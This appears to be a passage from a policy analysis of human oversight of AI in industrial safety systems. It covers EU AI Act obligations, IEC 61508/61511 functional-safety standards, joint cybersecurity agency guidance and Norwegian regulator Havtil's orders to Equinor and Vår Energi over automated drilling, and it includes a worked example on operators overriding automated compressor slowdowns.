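In the third case, a system can be a safety component even if its supplier doesn't mention safety in its marketing. The European Commission gives the example of software meant to make a household gas boiler more efficient, which counts as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Missed faults count as malfunctions too. Even then, the system is high-risk only if the rules for the product require an assessment by an independent body.

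The July amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct duties for AI in machinery, because manufacturers would otherwise have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two.

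This saves manufacturers work, but it may leave a gap for the people who use the machines. The new requirements must reflect Article 14, so manufacturers will have to build in ways for people to oversee the AI. But the European Union didn't include Article 26 among the provisions to carry over, so a plant that buys the machine will have no matching duty under these rules to give anyone the competence, training and authority to use those controls. General workplace safety law still applies, and so does Article 26 if the system also counts as critical infrastructure.

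The change covers only machinery. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stay under the full AI Act, and refineries have a lot of both. Two AI systems on the same compressor could fall under different rules if one protects the machine and the other protects an attached pressure vessel.

### What the functional-safety standards demand

The standards for safety functions are older than the AI laws and define authority much more precisely. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries. Regulators and companies drawing up contracts often use them as the benchmark, though neither is a law.

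A company that follows these standards must determine how much each safety function has to reduce a risk, design the function to achieve that reduction, and keep testing it until the plant retires it. People who didn't do the work must assess it, and they must be more independent for more critical functions. The company must also analyze the effects of each software change before making it, which would be difficult with a model that retrains itself every night.

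IEC 61511 requires the company to identify who is responsible for each stage of a safety system's life and to make sure those people know it. Its rules also make it easier for a person to stop the equipment than to prevent or undo a stop. People should normally be able to trip the equipment by hand without going through the safety system's computer. After a trip, the equipment normally stays in its safe state until somebody resets it. The plant may keep running with a safety function bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that the substitute measures are good enough.

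The standard also lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a control system that doesn't meet the requirements for a safety system. A larger claim would be hard to justify for maintenance software, which also depends on somebody reading its output and responding. In the calculation above, the plant needed a fivefold reduction from the software, which is already ambitious.

It is very difficult to show that a machine-learning model is reliable enough to be a safety function. A SIL 2 function must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous occasions. To be 95% confident of this from tests alone, a company would need 299 successes in a row, because a function that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of that:

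0.99²⁹⁹ = 5%

If each compressor meets a dangerous condition once every ten years, a fleet of 100 would take about 30 years to produce 299 real cases. Simulations are faster, but they include only the situations that engineers thought of. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a conventional trip from its sensor, logic and valve, whose faults they understand well.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely mentions AI. Its tables of software techniques list AI only as a way to correct faults, and advise against it at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes three groups: AI that performs a safety function, AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, and AI that can't affect it. Predictive maintenance usually belongs in the middle group, because a missed fault can increase how often the safety trip has to work.

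The technical report offers guidance but no requirements a company could certify against. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would set such requirements but was still in preparation in 2025. For now, the simplest way to comply with the functional-safety standards is to keep AI out of the safety function.

### The joint guidance on operational technology

Cybersecurity agencies have given more specific advice about AI in plants. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, from countries including Canada, Germany and the UK, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance is voluntary.

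The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety". In their view, large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in operational technology. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can grow before an operator notices them. They also advise companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's performance falls below a safe level, and to make sure conventional automation or manual control can take over.

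For predictive maintenance, the agencies describe a system that can read plant data but not change anything. It should log its inputs and outputs under its own identity, so investigators can tell the AI's actions from a person's. Companies should also know how its false alarm rate compares with the base rate of real faults. In the earlier pump example, this comparison showed that most alerts were false.

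In the guidance's worked example, a fictional company is considering AI for an industrial generator. It wants to detect failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. False alarms should be rare, and each alarm should come with enough context for someone to act on it.

The example lists only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that the software could miss a failure, which may be far more expensive. None of the targets measures safety either. Suppose the generator is out of service for 100 hours a year, 60 for planned maintenance and 40 because of breakdowns. A manager who skips 25 hours of planned maintenance meets the downtime target immediately, but the generator is probably less safe.

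The example also includes little about who makes decisions. It lists an operations team that schedules maintenance, maintenance staff who do the repairs, and equipment owners who bear the costs. It doesn't specify who may reject a warning, who may run the generator past the 30 days, or who decides if operations and maintenance disagree. The rest of the guidance calls for clear roles and responsibilities only in general terms. The word "operator" can mean either the company that owns a plant or the person in its control room, so a recommendation to give control "to the operator" leaves unclear who should have it.

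Some of this vagueness is justified, because the agencies wrote for power stations, waterworks and factories in seven countries, and no single list of job titles would suit them all. But they could have asked each company to write down who may override the system, who may defer the work and what happens if nobody answers, which would have added three lines to the generator example.

### Norway's rules and how the regulator enforces them

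Norway instead applies its existing safety rules to AI. In 2025, Havtil sent petroleum companies a letter explaining how. The letter created no new duties, but the regulations it explains are binding, and Havtil can issue orders under them.

Besides keeping shutdown systems independent, companies must meet several requirements that affect authority:

| What the regulations require | What it could mean for maintenance software |
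|---|---|
| Users can monitor and control safety-related systems safely at all times, with enough competent staff | The night shift needs someone who can judge the software's warnings |
| The company can follow up decisions that AI has informed | The plant records who deferred a repair and why |
| The display makes limitations and uncertainty clear | The engineer sees a range of failure dates instead of "49 days" |
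| Tests cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation | The supplier tests the software with a broken sensor |
| Users and employee representatives take part when AI affects safety | Technicians help decide how the plant handles alerts |

The staffing requirement goes further than Article 26. A company could formally comply with the EU rule by naming a qualified overseer, but Havtil can ask whether there are enough people to do the job.

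Havtil's recent orders on automated drilling show how this works in practice. They concern control software and don't mention machine learning, but one of the main rules behind them requires new technology to be qualified before use, and the letter applies that rule, among others, to AI.

The longer case involves Equinor and a drilling control system called Novos. After an audit in spring 2022, Havtil ordered the company to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, which was already in use on five installations. Three meetings followed in 2023, and Havtil repeatedly asked Equinor to clarify its criteria.

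Havtil then learned that Novos was being extended to more rigs. At a meeting in September 2025, Equinor confirmed this and said it still rated the system's readiness as level 4, "ready for first use". The rating had not changed since the 2022 audit, although five installations were already using the system then. Havtil (2025) called the expansion a serious breach and issued a new order on 19 December. Equinor had until 1 June 2026 to show that Novos could meet the requirements, and could not use it on any more installations before doing so.

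The new order came three and a half years after the first and didn't require Equinor to stop using Novos where it was already running. The regulator may have judged that switching it off would itself be risky, but a company could conclude that it is better to install a system before qualifying it.

The order to Vår Energi, another oil and gas company, came sooner. Havtil audited the company's plans for automated drilling in December 2025 and found three breaches in how it qualified technology, analysed risks and handled its own departures from the rules. On 5 February, Havtil (2026) ordered the company to write criteria that reflect actual conditions of use and to show that the technology meets the requirements. Vår Energi had two weeks to produce a binding plan and had to complete the rest of the order before putting the systems into use.

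That last deadline is better than a calendar date because the systems stay off if Vår Energi does nothing. The company, rather than the people on the rig, therefore bears the consequences of delay. Equinor's 2022 order had the opposite effect, because Novos kept running while the two sides discussed the criteria.

Both companies must notify Havtil when they have carried out the orders. Havtil's notices don't show that either has done so, although Equinor's deadline passed in June. The orders concern whether a company may use the automation at all, which Havtil has made depend on evidence. They don't specify who on a rig may override it.

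### Whether mandatory oversight is always safer

The case for requiring human oversight rests on the ways AI can fail, which the European Union lists as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. Designers can't foresee every failure, so they can't build a safeguard for each one. A person may notice a problem that nobody planned for, such as a loose sensor. The AI Act's original recitals add that people need to be able to decide whether and how to intervene, and to stop a system that doesn't work as intended.

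Critics could doubt that adding a person makes a system safer. People are poor at monitoring automation for long periods, and the managers Havtil's staff met often treated having a human present as proof of safety. A legal requirement could encourage the same mistake. A supplier with an unreliable model might add an override button instead of improving it, and the operator would be blamed when the model failed.

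A person can also override the software when it is right. In an example with invented figures, software slows a compressor automatically when it detects danger, and the operator can cancel the slowdown. Out of 1,000 slowdowns, 100 are necessary. An unnecessary slowdown costs $20,000, and cancelling a necessary one causes $2 million in damage on average.

| The operator cancels | Saved on needless slowdowns | Lost on necessary ones | Net effect |
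|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the needless and 10% of the necessary | $10.8 million | $20 million | −$9.2 million |
| 60% of the needless and 5% of the necessary | $10.8 million | $10 million | +$0.8 million |
| 60% of the needless and 1% of the necessary | $10.8 million | $2 million | +$8.8 million |

The operator in the first row is quite good at telling necessary slowdowns from unnecessary ones, but the plant would still be better off if she couldn't cancel any. Letting her cancel slowdowns helps the plant only if she cancels fewer than 5.4% of the necessary ones.

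The right to order a stop that the software has missed is much easier to defend than the right to override the software's output, because a mistaken stop usually means lost production. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists both powers together. Read literally, a right to override any output could even let an operator cancel an AI-based emergency trip, which would count as a bypass under IEC 61511.

The Act requires overseers to have these powers only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can reasonably argue that nobody should be able to cancel a trip during the two seconds it has to act. Besides oversight, high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data and accuracy. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so an override button isn't enough if the person using it is too tired to oversee the system properly.

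The critics are therefore right about badly designed oversight, but their argument is weaker against the law as written. The greater danger is that nobody checks whether the oversight works. A regulator could ask a company to test its operators with simulated slowdowns and report how many necessary and unnecessary ones they cancel. If operators at this plant cancelled 10% of the necessary slowdowns, the company should either remove their power to cancel or require a second person to agree. In both cases, operators should remain free to stop the compressor at any time.
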